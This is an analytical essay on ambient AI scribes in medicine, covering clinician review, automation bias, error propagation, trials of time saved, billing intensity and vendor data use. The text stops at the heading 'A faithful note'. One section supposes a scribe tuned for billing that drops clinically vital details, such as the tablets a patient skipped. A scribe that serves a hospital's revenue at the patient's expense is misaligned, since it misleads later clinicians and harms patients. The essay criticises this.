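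People, rather than AI models, would have to judge what the notes leave out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, most models that compared a flawed note with a complete one were good at spotting added or altered content but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. To keep reviewers consistent, a group of clinicians could agree in advance on which facts from each visit matter.

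Patients who dislike being recorded would not take part, so studies of real visits would miss some of the most sensitive conversations. Simulations could fill that gap. They could also test how a patient's speech affects the notes if actors with different accents and people with speech impairments performed the same script. Any difference in the notes would then come from how they spoke, not from the medical problem they described.

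The test would need far more than 18 pairs of notes. If 5.3% of one scribe's drafts contain a serious error and 3% of another's do, researchers would need roughly 1,200 drafts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing groups of speakers would take a similar number of drafts per group. This is affordable for a large health system or a national programme, but not for a family practice.

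The results would also go out of date. None of the three vendors gave Fox and colleagues a version number, so a clinic using the same product a few months later couldn't tell whether the findings still applied. Vendors would have to label each version and announce changes, and an independent tester would have to repeat at least part of the test after a major update.

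## Whether clinician review catches errors as records drift

Most accuracy studies assess the scribe's draft, but a patient's chart contains the version a clinician has reviewed and signed. Health systems rely on clinicians to find the mistakes, and NHS England promises patients in its sample notice that the clinician will check the notes. A patient who accepts the scribe because of that promise is relying on a check that may be careful or cursory.

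Clinician review may also work less well over time. Documentation drift, a gradual change in what records contain, can happen because the vendor updates the software, clinicians check less carefully, or AI text in old notes feeds into new ones.

### A draft until someone signs it

Atiku's comparison of 74 official documents covered rules on review as well as consent. Atiku found the documents, all in English, by searching Google and official websites for PDFs and following up references until 10 May 2026. Atiku read each document in full and recorded which of 17 topics it covered, such as verification or training. A second reading cut the matches from 714 to 370 because many passages didn't meet the final definition of the topic.

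Atiku coded everything alone, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed. The size of the cut suggests that much depended on judgement. Atiku also left out guidance from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association, which have no regulatory authority but may give more practical advice on checking. The analysis covers only documents, so it can't show what clinicians do.

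Atiku's central idea is the "drafting fiction". A legal fiction treats something as true because doing so is useful, as when the law treats a company as a person. Official guidance similarly treats AI text as provisional until a clinician approves it, and as a professional record afterwards. Atiku does not mean that anyone is lying. The convention lets hospitals reassure patients and makes a named person responsible for each note. But approval makes the text safer only if the clinician has found and corrected its errors.

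Organisations use clinician review for different purposes. Royal Devon, an English hospital trust, promises in a patient leaflet that clinicians will "always review the notes". The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants clinicians to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner asks for software that flags unreviewed text and prevents its disclosure until someone has reviewed it.

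Few of the documents about scribes specify how long a careful review should take or how clinics should protect that time. The documents also leave open what the clinician should compare the draft with. A doctor who checks it against the transcript straight after the visit and one who skims it at six in the evening, relying on memory, could both claim to have followed the guidance.

In Great Britain, clinician review also affects how regulators classify the software. According to Fox and colleagues, a scribe that summarises a consultation is not a medical device there, provided a clinician reviews the summary. NHS England had said in its 2025 guidance that software producing summaries probably was a device. If clinicians seldom check the summaries properly, the argument for not classifying scribes as devices is much weaker.

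### What clinicians change, and how long it takes

In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. Taylor and colleagues got these figures from the vendor, which could supply them for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty may explain some of this variation, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine, although the ear, nose and throat figure comes from only 21 notes.

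Physicians don't always edit a draft to correct an error. Physicians in the pilot found a problem in about a third of the drafts they rated, but they edited about 85% of the drafts in the vendor's data. If the two samples were similar, physicians edited at least half of all drafts without having an error to report. For example, a doctor might decide on a blood test after the patient leaves and add it to the plan, even though the scribe made no mistake.

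Some of the editing corrects the scribe's work. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians who had more complex cases and faced closer billing and legal scrutiny reported putting more effort into correcting errors, restoring missing details and rewriting text to suit their specialty. Clinicians edited the assessment and plan most heavily. Some used the scribe only for sections they considered reliable, so they may have edited little because they chose carefully where to use it.

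Clinicians also change the length and wording of drafts. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* mostly criticized the notes' length and the amount of editing they needed, although some valued the extra detail. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 84.5% of clinicians edited moderately, removing both everyday and clinical terms. Another 13.5% removed seven to eight times as many terms, probably because they restructured whole drafts.

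Not all drafts are too long. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of none across 248 notes. Removing invented content usually requires deleting or replacing words, so either the scribe invented little or the doctors left some of it in. These studies compare drafts with signed notes, so they don't show whether medical records as a whole are getting longer over the years.

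Estimates of review time depend on whether the clinician only reads the note or also corrects it. The emergency department study estimated that reading all the AI text would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds per note. *For the record*, a review of the research, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 visits a day would spend 90 minutes editing.

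*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes by 164 emergency clinicians who sometimes used an AI scribe and sometimes didn't. They actively edited AI-assisted notes for a median of 19.2 minutes and conventional notes for 18.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clinicians evidently did more than approve the AI drafts, but it is unclear from the times whether they were looking for errors or adding what the drafts lacked.

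Physicians' edits don't always make a document measurably better. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an AI system that interviewed simulated patients and wrote notes for physicians to approve. The physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases, but an independent panel found no significant improvement in the appropriateness of diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits. The system did much more than a scribe does, and many of the edits only shortened its text, so this is weak evidence about how well physicians correct AI scribes' mistakes.

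### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, can make people act on wrong information or overlook what is missing. A doctor might sign a note with the wrong dose, or not notice that the draft leaves out an allergy.

Doctors may review an AI scribe's notes less carefully when the scribe is usually accurate. Bala (2026) argues in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* that a scribe that was wrong half the time would keep doctors alert, while one that is right 95% of the time encourages them to skim. Bala is an analyst at a medical billing company and offers no experiment to support this claim.

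*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

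Doctors checking a note have an advantage over these radiologists because they were at the visit and often know what happened. But serious errors are much rarer in scribes' drafts than in the experiment, which could make doctors less watchful. So we can't use the mammogram figures to estimate how many errors doctors miss in notes.

The best evidence on how often clinicians check AI text comes from *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 56 health professionals at a Romanian hospital who used AI for documentation at least weekly. On average, they said they checked 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line, and 36 had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less. Most respondents used ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries, so the results may not apply to scribes. They may also have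 overstated how carefully they check.

The most direct way to measure review would be to plant errors in scribes' drafts and count the ones clinicians correct. A search in late 2026 found no such experiment. One could be fairly small, since about 40 planted errors in each of two groups would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 50%. Researchers could use simulated visits to keep false information out of real charts.

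### From missed errors to records

Nobody knows what share of scribe errors clinicians catch, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a clinician sees 20 patients a day and uses the scribe for all of them. If 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, which is close to the rate in the UC Davis pilot, the clinician gets one such draft a day. If the clinician catches 80% of these errors, an average of one enters the record every five working days. At 50%, the average is one every two working days.

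| Share of serious errors caught | Missed per clinician per day | Missed per 1,000 clinicians per day | Missed per 1,000 clinicians in 220 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 200 | 44,000 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 500 | 110,000 |

If its clinicians caught half of all serious errors instead of four-fifths, a health system with 1,000 clinicians would therefore add 300 more of these errors to its records each day. Most might never harm anyone, because a later clinician may notice the mistake or never need the information. The figures also don't measure the net effect of using a scribe, since clinicians make errors when they write notes themselves.

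A health system can't judge its scribe by counting corrections, because the count depends on both how many errors the scribe makes and how many of them clinicians catch. If 1,000 drafts contain 50 serious errors and clinicians catch 80% of them, they make 40 corrections and miss ten errors. Suppose corrections later fall to 20 per 1,000 drafts. The scribe may have improved and now make only 25 errors, of which clinicians still catch 80%, leaving five in the records. Or the scribe may still make 50 errors, of which clinicians now catch only 40%, leaving 30.

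One way to distinguish them is to have the same people edit drafts to a fixed standard. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries from four successive generations of AI models until each was clinically acceptable, and the researchers recorded how much text the physicians changed and how long it took. A health system could have the same independent editors do this with a sample of its scribe's drafts every few months. If the editors find as many errors as before but the system's own clinicians correct fewer, the clinicians have probably become less careful.

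### When the vendor changes the software

A scribe's accuracy can change without the clinic doing anything. Testers in South West England, whose 2025 report Atiku quotes, found errors in summaries from every product they tried. They also found that accuracy was "not consistent over time", because suppliers regularly updated the underlying algorithms.

This finding is good evidence that one test can't permanently establish a product's accuracy, but it doesn't mean that scribes are getting worse. An update may fix more errors than it introduces, but clinicians who have learned where the old version went wrong could still miss the new errors. For example, if an update fixed drug names but the scribe began to leave out doses, a doctor used to correcting the names might keep checking them closely and overlook the missing doses.

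Clinics can't easily notice such a change because vendors may not tell users which version they have. Atiku found that NHS England expects organisations to monitor their scribes, and that medical device regulators expect monitoring throughout a product's life. But the documents don't consistently specify which errors to count or how much worse a scribe must get before a clinic should act.

### When clinicians relax

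Clinicians may check every line of an AI scribe's drafts in the first week and only glance at them six months later. A brief search in late 2026 found no study that tracked editing over a long period of use. The UC Davis pilot lasted two months. Taylor and colleagues recommend that health systems watch for changes in the share of notes that clinicians edit heavily or leave unedited. Bala also treats it as a warning sign when a physician stops editing.

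The Romanian survey is consistent with this worry, because respondents who trusted more tended to check less. But they were surveyed only once, so the results can't show that their trust grew with use or caused them to check less. Clinicians could also edit less because they have learned to use the scribe well, for instance by stating the dose aloud so that the draft records it correctly.

Other pressures may matter more than trust. If a clinic fills the time the scribe saves with more appointments, clinicians have less time for review even if they trust the scribe no more than before. They may also put off checking until the end of the day, when they have seen many other patients and find it harder to remember what a draft left out. Researchers who study editing over time would therefore need to record how busy clinicians were and when they reviewed each note.

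### When old AI text feeds new notes

An error in a signed note can spread if a person or another AI tool uses that note to write the next one. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using records of 300 hospital admissions that predate AI-written notes. They altered the records and had AI models summarise each patient's stay.

In their first experiment, they inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the record. New summaries of the record became slightly worse. At 50%, an AI evaluator rated their accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the added text was snippets copied from human notes. This drop was about half the variation between repeated summaries of the same record, but similarity to the clinician's own summary fell for all seven models tested. Having an AI rephrase the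 copied human notes without changing their content made no difference, so the harm seems to come from what AI summaries include and leave out rather than from how they are worded.

The second experiment relates more directly to the concern about errors. The researchers added a diagnosis that the record didn't otherwise contain, worded as an unconfirmed possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often occurs alongside the patient's illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When the models repeated the diagnosis, they almost always kept it as a possibility, and they stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases.

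A diagnosis can do harm even if it is recorded only as a possibility. A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged the planted diagnosis to be both genuine and unsupported in only 14. The model had repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Standard measures of overall quality didn't detect the problem, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would miss it.

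Liu and colleagues planted the errors and tested only one round of rewriting, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals or whether errors build up over the years. The study also tested models that summarise charts, whereas a scribe that works only from the recording never reads the old notes. Such a scribe can still pick up an old error if the doctor reads it aloud. Suppose a draft wrongly records diabetes, as one did at UC Davis, and the doctor signs it. At the next visit a colleague says, "I see you have diabetes", and the patient, who is hard of hearing, nods. The scribe at that visit could accurately record what the colleague said and repeat the false diagnosis.

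Errors spread this way long before AI, because clinicians copy text from one note to the next. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 54% to 78% of the text in hospital records duplicated earlier notes. Scribes might reduce this copying, since AI-assisted notes in the emergency department network were much less likely to contain copied text. No one knows whether scribes make errors spread more or less overall. To find out, researchers would have to follow real patients' records for several years and trace each error to its source.

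### Whether clinicians should have to attest

The best argument for relying on clinicians is that nobody else is as well placed to check the note, since the clinician was at the visit, examined the patient and knows which treatment they agreed on. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition mistakes are often garbled words, which are easier to notice than a fluent sentence about something that never happened.

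Requiring clinicians to attest formally that a note is accurate and complete can strengthen review. Cleveland Clinic requires this attestation, but Ontario's programme did not. The requirement reminds clinicians to read the draft and makes it harder for them to blame the software later. The attestation also shows the next doctor that a colleague has taken responsibility for the note.

A clinician can click the attestation box without reading the note, and after a hundred notes the click may be a habit. A false attestation may be worse than none, because the next doctor may rely on a check that never took place. The patients suing Sharp HealthCare similarly allege that their charts recorded consent they had not given.

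A hospital could look for false attestations by recording how long each draft was open. The median draft in the emergency department study was 168 words, which takes about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, so a clinician who signs a draft of that length after three seconds has not read it. But a clinician who had a draft open for two minutes may have been answering the phone instead of reading. Managers could also use the log to monitor staff, which some clinicians would reasonably resist.

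An attestation is therefore good evidence of who is responsible for a note, but weak evidence that anyone read it. It is most defensible when the clinician has time to do the review it describes. Atiku warns that if review is rushed or unsupported, the fiction that the AI only drafts the note concentrates responsibility on the clinician after the hospital and vendor have made the AI's text normal. If an employer requires both the scribe and the attestation but leaves no time for review, the clinician has to finish late or sign a statement that may be false. The employer can then point to the signature if an error harms a patient.

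## Whose interests the scribe serves

An employer that requires clinicians to use an AI scribe can defend the requirement more easily if clinicians gain more from it than they lose. The same is true for patients when a clinic turns away those who decline the scribe. But researchers have measured the benefits to clinicians and hospitals much more thoroughly than the benefits to patients.

### Two randomised trials with clinicians

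Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot scribe, use the Nabla scribe, or write notes as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. According to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), time spent on each note fell by 9.5% in the Nabla group compared with the control group. DAX made no statistically significant difference.

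UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors with Nabla became 41 seconds faster per note and doctors in the control group 18 seconds faster, a difference of 23 seconds. Over 20 visits, that is less than eight minutes. But doctors with Nabla used it in only 29.5% of visits, so it probably saved more than 23 seconds per note when they used it.

Burnout scores improved by about 7% in both scribe groups relative to the control group. Doctors with DAX felt better without saving much time, perhaps because they no longer had to type or memorise details while listening. Doctors also knew whether they had a scribe, and those who expected it to help may have given better ratings as a result. Burnout was a secondary outcome, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the result. Doctors reported that the scribes "occasionally" produced clinically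 significant inaccuracies, mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial of Abridge's scribe at the University of Wisconsin's health system. All 66 clinicians eventually got the scribe, but at randomly assigned times, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfilment rose, but too little to be meaningful.

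Clinicians in Wisconsin also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. Work outside normal hours seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the most extreme 3% of observations. An AI model rated the notes 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The thoroughness score is the weaker evidence because AI models are poor at detecting omissions.

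These trials are good evidence that a scribe can relieve clinicians who are willing to use one, but much weaker evidence about clinicians who would use one only if required. The Wisconsin trial enrolled only people willing to use the technology, and the UCLA doctors left their scribes off in about two-thirds of visits. Requiring the scribe in every visit would mostly affect clinicians who would otherwise leave it off, and they may have good reasons to.

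### Why before-and-after studies are weaker

Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed 263 clinicians in six American health systems before they started using Abridge's scribe and again after 30 days. Ursin and Salloch cite this study, in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Fewer than 190 of the clinicians contributed to that result, mainly because one health system didn't ask about burnout.

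The study had no control group, which matters because doctors in the UCLA trial became 18 seconds faster per note even without a scribe. Researchers who followed only the Nabla group would have credited the software with all 41 seconds. Burnout can also fall without a scribe, because a busy season ends or because people who volunteer when they are unusually exhausted tend to feel better a month later.

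In the study by Olson and colleagues, 272 of the 451 participants completed both surveys, and those who disliked the scribe may have been more likely to drop out. The surveys were not anonymous, and Abridge distributed them for five of the six health systems. One author is affiliated with Abridge, but the two researchers who analysed the data received no payment from the company.

A smaller pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found no significant change in burnout. The scribe's heaviest users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most clinicians reported saving several hours a week outside clinic time. Although the two figures measure different things, the gap is a reason to prefer computer logs to clinicians' own estimates.

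Reviews disagree about the size of the benefit. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* combined results from several studies and concluded that a new study might find no improvement in burnout. It also noted that most of the evidence concerns two products, Abridge and DAX. *Beyond Time Saved* cites another analysis that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload across 14 studies, but most of the research it covered was low quality.

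### What hospitals gain

In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who got access to a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five American academic health centres between 2023 and 2025. They looked at how much each group changed over time, which removes differences that already existed between the groups. Clinicians with a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation. Each also saw 0.49 more patients a week and brought in an estimated $167 more a month.

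The reported reductions are in minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* calls them "daily" reductions, which is accurate only for someone who sees patients for eight hours a day, and many academic doctors spend part of the week on research or teaching. A doctor with 16 scheduled patient hours a week would save about 32 minutes of documentation a week.

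| Source | Time saved on notes | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Health, Nabla group | 23 seconds | Per note |
| *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* | 13.6 minutes | Per day, heaviest users only |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16 minutes | Per eight hours of scheduled patient time |
| Consultant360, on the Wisconsin trial | About 22 minutes | Per day |

Clinicians at the five centres saved more time on documentation than in the record overall, so they probably spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the record, such as answering patients' messages. Their time in the record outside working hours did not change significantly. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to get the scribe, so those who expected to benefit may account for some of the savings.

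The extra revenue is about $79 per additional visit, close to what Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, pays for a routine appointment. Extra visits could therefore explain most of the gain. It is harder to tell whether the money covers the cost of the software. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* reports that Riverside Health, a Virginia health system, declined to tell reporters what it pays Abridge, and that Abridge declined to give its prices.

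*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) found a larger financial gain at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The study measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' work. Each week, the 698 physicians who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more units and saw 0.80 more patients than other physicians. At Medicare's rates, the additional units are worth $3,044 per physician a year. UCSF was also one of the five centres in the other study, so the two results are not fully independent.

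UCSF reports that units billed rose 5.8% and visits rose 2.8%, so about half of the increase in units seems to have come from billing more for each visit. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether physicians were providing more services, recording their work more accurately, or upcoding (billing for a more complex visit than took place). Insurers did not deny more of these physicians' claims, but an insurer can pay a claim without checking it against the visit.

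Replacing human scribes may save a hospital more than extra visits bring in. In Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million, about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped. Afshar and Baumann don't give the price of the AI licences, so the net saving is unclear. If a hospital ends its human scribe service, a clinician who declines the AI also loses the easiest alternative to typing.

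### Whether fuller notes lead to higher bills

American insurers pay more for complex outpatient visits, and the doctor's note has to justify the level billed. Hospital payments rise when a patient's record includes certain complications. A scribe that captures more of the conversation can therefore increase the bill even when the patient's care stays the same.

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, by the health data company Trilliant Health, examined insurance claims from six health systems that had announced they were using scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established patients. Trilliant thinks the most likely explanation is that doctors used to record too little.

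The study can't show how much of the increase came from scribes. It had no comparison group, it began years before most scribes were in use, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021. Billing also increased across American physician offices, where the share of established patients' visits billed at the second-highest level rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

Insurers are more suspicious. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital claims for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. In one group of hospitals, the share of maternity patients diagnosed with anaemia from blood loss rose from 4.0% to 12.3% in three years, while the share who had a transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. The insurers argue that the hospitals changed their coding and not their care.

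Hospitals reply that a patient can have anaemia without needing a transfusion. An expert quoted by HFMA, the association for health-care finance staff, pointed out that doctors often treat anaemia with iron or monitor the patient. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims "unsubstantiated" and attributes rising complexity partly to older and sicker patients.

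An ageing population does little to explain the rise in anaemia diagnoses after childbirth, and earlier under-recording explains only part of it. The other hospitals in the analysis diagnosed this anaemia in about 8% of maternity patients throughout. The first group may have been catching up until it reached that level, but its rate then rose well above it. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is fairly strong evidence of overcoding there, although the insurer had a financial interest in the result.

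The study by Wennberg and colleagues is much weaker evidence against scribes, because it did not compare hospitals that used scribes with hospitals that didn't, and many hospitals had also bought separate software that searches charts for billable diagnoses. Axios reports that insurers and providers in a Peterson Health Technology Institute working group agreed that billed complexity had risen, particularly in 2025 as scribes spread, but that good data for that year were not yet available.

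The Wisconsin trial offers evidence for the hospitals' side. Diagnosis codes matched the documentation better when clinicians used the scribe, scoring 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 when they wrote notes themselves. But the score only compares the code with the note, so if a draft overstated an illness and the clinician signed it, a code for that illness would still match.

The financial benefit may also be temporary. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, warn of an "arms race" in which providers use scribes to support higher bills and insurers respond by cutting payments. In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many high-level claims unless the documentation clearly supported them. If insurers cut their basic rates because most notes are longer, a doctor who writes short notes by hand will earn less for the same work. Clinics would then have a financial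 reason to require the scribe even if it no longer gave them an advantage.

### What patients gain

The most plausible benefit to patients is a more attentive clinician. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, clinicians' ratings of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin said clinicians were more present, explanations were clearer and notes were easier to read. But the researchers invited 856 patients and interviewed only 20, and people who dislike AI may have been less likely to volunteer.

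Patients could also benefit from shorter waits. An additional 0.49 visits a week is about one more appointment per clinician every two weeks, which could mean many more appointments across a large health system. However, although clinicians in the study by Olson and colleagues became slightly more willing to add an urgent patient, the number they thought they could add did not change significantly. One clinician quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, which analysed clinicians' comments about scribes, wrote that AI "didn't make it any easier to see more patients".

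Neither randomised trial set out to measure patients' health. UCLA Health calls for longer studies of patients' experience and the quality and cost of care. A less exhausted doctor may make better decisions, and a fuller note may remind the next doctor of a condition that needs treatment, but a missed error could cancel out either benefit.

Some patients may also pay more. Trilliant gives $10 to $40 as an example of the price difference between one billing level and the next. Even if the visit felt the same, a patient who hasn't met their insurance deductible could have to pay that difference.

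This evidence supports offering patients a scribe. It gives much weaker support for requiring one as a condition of care, because patients can judge whether a doctor's fuller attention is worth being recorded. A patient who would rather have the doctor type notes than be recorded loses that option if the clinic requires a scribe.

### What vendors can keep

Vendors earn money from subscriptions, but Dai and colleagues expect the most successful ones to also profit from the data they accumulate. In the United States, a vendor's contract with the clinic largely determines what the vendor can do with data from a patient's visit. HIPAA lets a vendor handle identifiable recordings on a clinic's behalf, within limits the contract sets. The contract can also let the vendor de-identify the data and use it to train models or develop new products.

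Patients in the study by Olson and colleagues learned that the original recording and transcript would be erased after "a short grace period". Deleting the audio does not remove what a model has already learned from it, but a patient who hears only that the clinic deletes recordings could reasonably believe that nothing is left. The family suing Dayton Children's Hospital objects to this kind of later use.

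Clinicians' corrections are valuable to a vendor as well. When a doctor changes "no chest pain" to "chest pain on exertion", the draft and the corrected note show a mistake and its correction. If the contract allows the vendor to learn from edits, every clinician who must use the scribe is also doing unpaid work on the vendor's product. Patients may benefit when the next version makes fewer mistakes, but neither they nor their clinicians normally help negotiate the contract.

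### Whether managers can rate clinicians with it

Hospitals can already learn a lot about clinicians from scribe data without listening to a recording. For many of the clinicians they studied, Rotenstein and colleagues obtained the share of visits in which each one used a scribe, and linked it to that clinician's time in the record, number of visits and billing levels. They used this data for research, but a department head could use it to ask why one doctor's visits rarely reach the higher billing levels.

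Trilliant suggests that the recordings could help insurers check whether a bill is accurate, since a scribe creates a time-stamped record of each visit. Dai and colleagues want health systems to compare random recordings with signed notes to catch padding. Such audits could protect patients and the people who pay for care, but the auditor would also hear whether the doctor interrupted the patient or forgot to ask about allergies.

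None of these studies reports that an employer has used recordings to grade or discipline clinicians. But hospitals have the data to rate clinicians' use of the scribe and, where the vendor keeps the audio, could listen to it. A clinician who can't decline the scribe therefore depends on the employer's restraint, unless a contract or law limits what managers may do with the data.

### A note written for the bill

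A scribe can serve the hospital's finances at a patient's expense even if everything it writes is true. Private Medicare Advantage plans receive more public money for members with certain diagnoses. Suppose a 74-year-old member of one of these plans has diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure, all stable. She sees her doctor because a new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy, and she mentions that she skips it on days when she looks after her grandson.

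A scribe tuned for billing might begin the note with the patient's three chronic diseases and add the wording needed to support each code. It might reduce the reason for her visit to "reports dizziness" and leave out the tablets she skipped, which don't affect payment. Her doctor checks the draft for false statements, finds none and signs it. Three weeks later another doctor sees that her blood pressure is still high, assumes she takes the tablet every day, and doubles the dose.

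This is a hypothetical case, but vendors do advertise the revenue their scribes bring in. Dai and colleagues quote a July 2025 funding announcement in which Ambience, which supplies Cleveland Clinic's scribe, said its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". According to Wennberg and colleagues, another vendor promises hospitals an extra $13,000 per clinician a year. That is more than four times the gain at UCSF.

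A company could build such a scribe without intending to. If the company judges each new version by how many billable diagnoses the notes support, it will tend to keep changes that increase that number. It may never notice that skipped tablets are no longer recorded in the notes, because the omission wouldn't change anything it measures.

Recording the chronic diseases could still help this patient, since a doctor who knows about her kidney disease can avoid painkillers that might damage her kidneys. But the scribe leaves out other details to keep the note readable, and this could harm her. If she reads the note at home, she will see a long, accurate account of her illnesses and may not realise that it lacks the detail her next doctor most needs.

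## What a scribe must do when no one can refuse it

Refusing an AI scribe protects a patient from all of its faults, even if she doesn't know how often it gets drug names wrong or what the vendor's contract allows. When a patient can't refuse, or a clinician must use the scribe to keep a job, the people who build and run it have to protect them in other ways.

When patients and clinicians cannot easily refuse a scribe, one way to work out what it must do is to ask what a refusal would have protected, then look for behaviour by the scribe that would protect the same thing. Such behaviour is an alignment property if someone can test it and it keeps the scribe acting for the people it records.

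### Four interests in one note

In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to do what the people it serves want. Aligning a scribe is difficult even if the software works perfectly, because four parties want different things from the same note. Suppose a patient mentions that he stopped his blood pressure tablets for two weeks because he couldn't afford them. He wants his next doctor to know, but nobody else. His clinician wants a line she can check quickly and use to defend herself if he later has a stroke. The hospital wants wording that supports the bill, and the vendor wants to keep the exchange to improve its product.

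A scribe can't stay neutral between patient and clinician. Ursin and Salloch point out that it selects and rearranges information, so it affects what later readers believe about the patient. Whoever writes its instructions and chooses between versions largely decides whose interests come first. This is usually the vendor, which considers what the hospital will buy.

"AI Loyalty" (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an AI system is loyal to the extent that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them visible and puts its users first. But a scribe's user is the clinician and its customer is the hospital, so it could be loyal to the clinician and still fail the patient. A legal duty of loyalty could make the vendor answerable to patients, but engineers would still need to know what kind of scribe to build.

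A fixed order of priority would settle most of these conflicts. First, the note must be true, whatever anyone prefers. The clinician then decides which true facts belong in it, because she is responsible for the treatment. The patient decides about any use of the note beyond that treatment. The hospital and vendor can change the note's format and how fast it arrives, but not what the next doctor learns from it.

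### What refusing would have protected

| What refusing protects | Property that takes its place | Who must guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| A record free of the scribe's mistakes | Faithfulness to what people said and did, omissions included | Vendor, checked by an independent tester |
| The clinician's knowledge of where each statement came from | A link from each statement to its source, with doubt flagged | Vendor |
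| Freedom from false evidence | No statement about consent or an examination that did not occur | Vendor for the software, health system for its templates |
| Control over what leaves the room | Pause, exclusion and deletion at either person's request | Vendor and health system, by contract |
| A note written for care | No steering towards billing | Health system, with an outside audit |
| Privacy from companies and managers | No secondary use or staff rating without separate permission | Health system and vendor, backed by law or a union contract |
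| Safety from software that mishears some people | Comparable accuracy across speakers | Vendor, tested by a public body |
| Freedom from untested software | Announced and retested model changes | Vendor and its own suppliers |
| A record that a person wrote | Unreviewed text blocked from the record | Health system and vendor |

No regulator has set minimum standards for all of these properties. The standards suggested below are meant for a scribe that people can't decline, and an optional scribe could reasonably meet lower ones.

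### A faithful note

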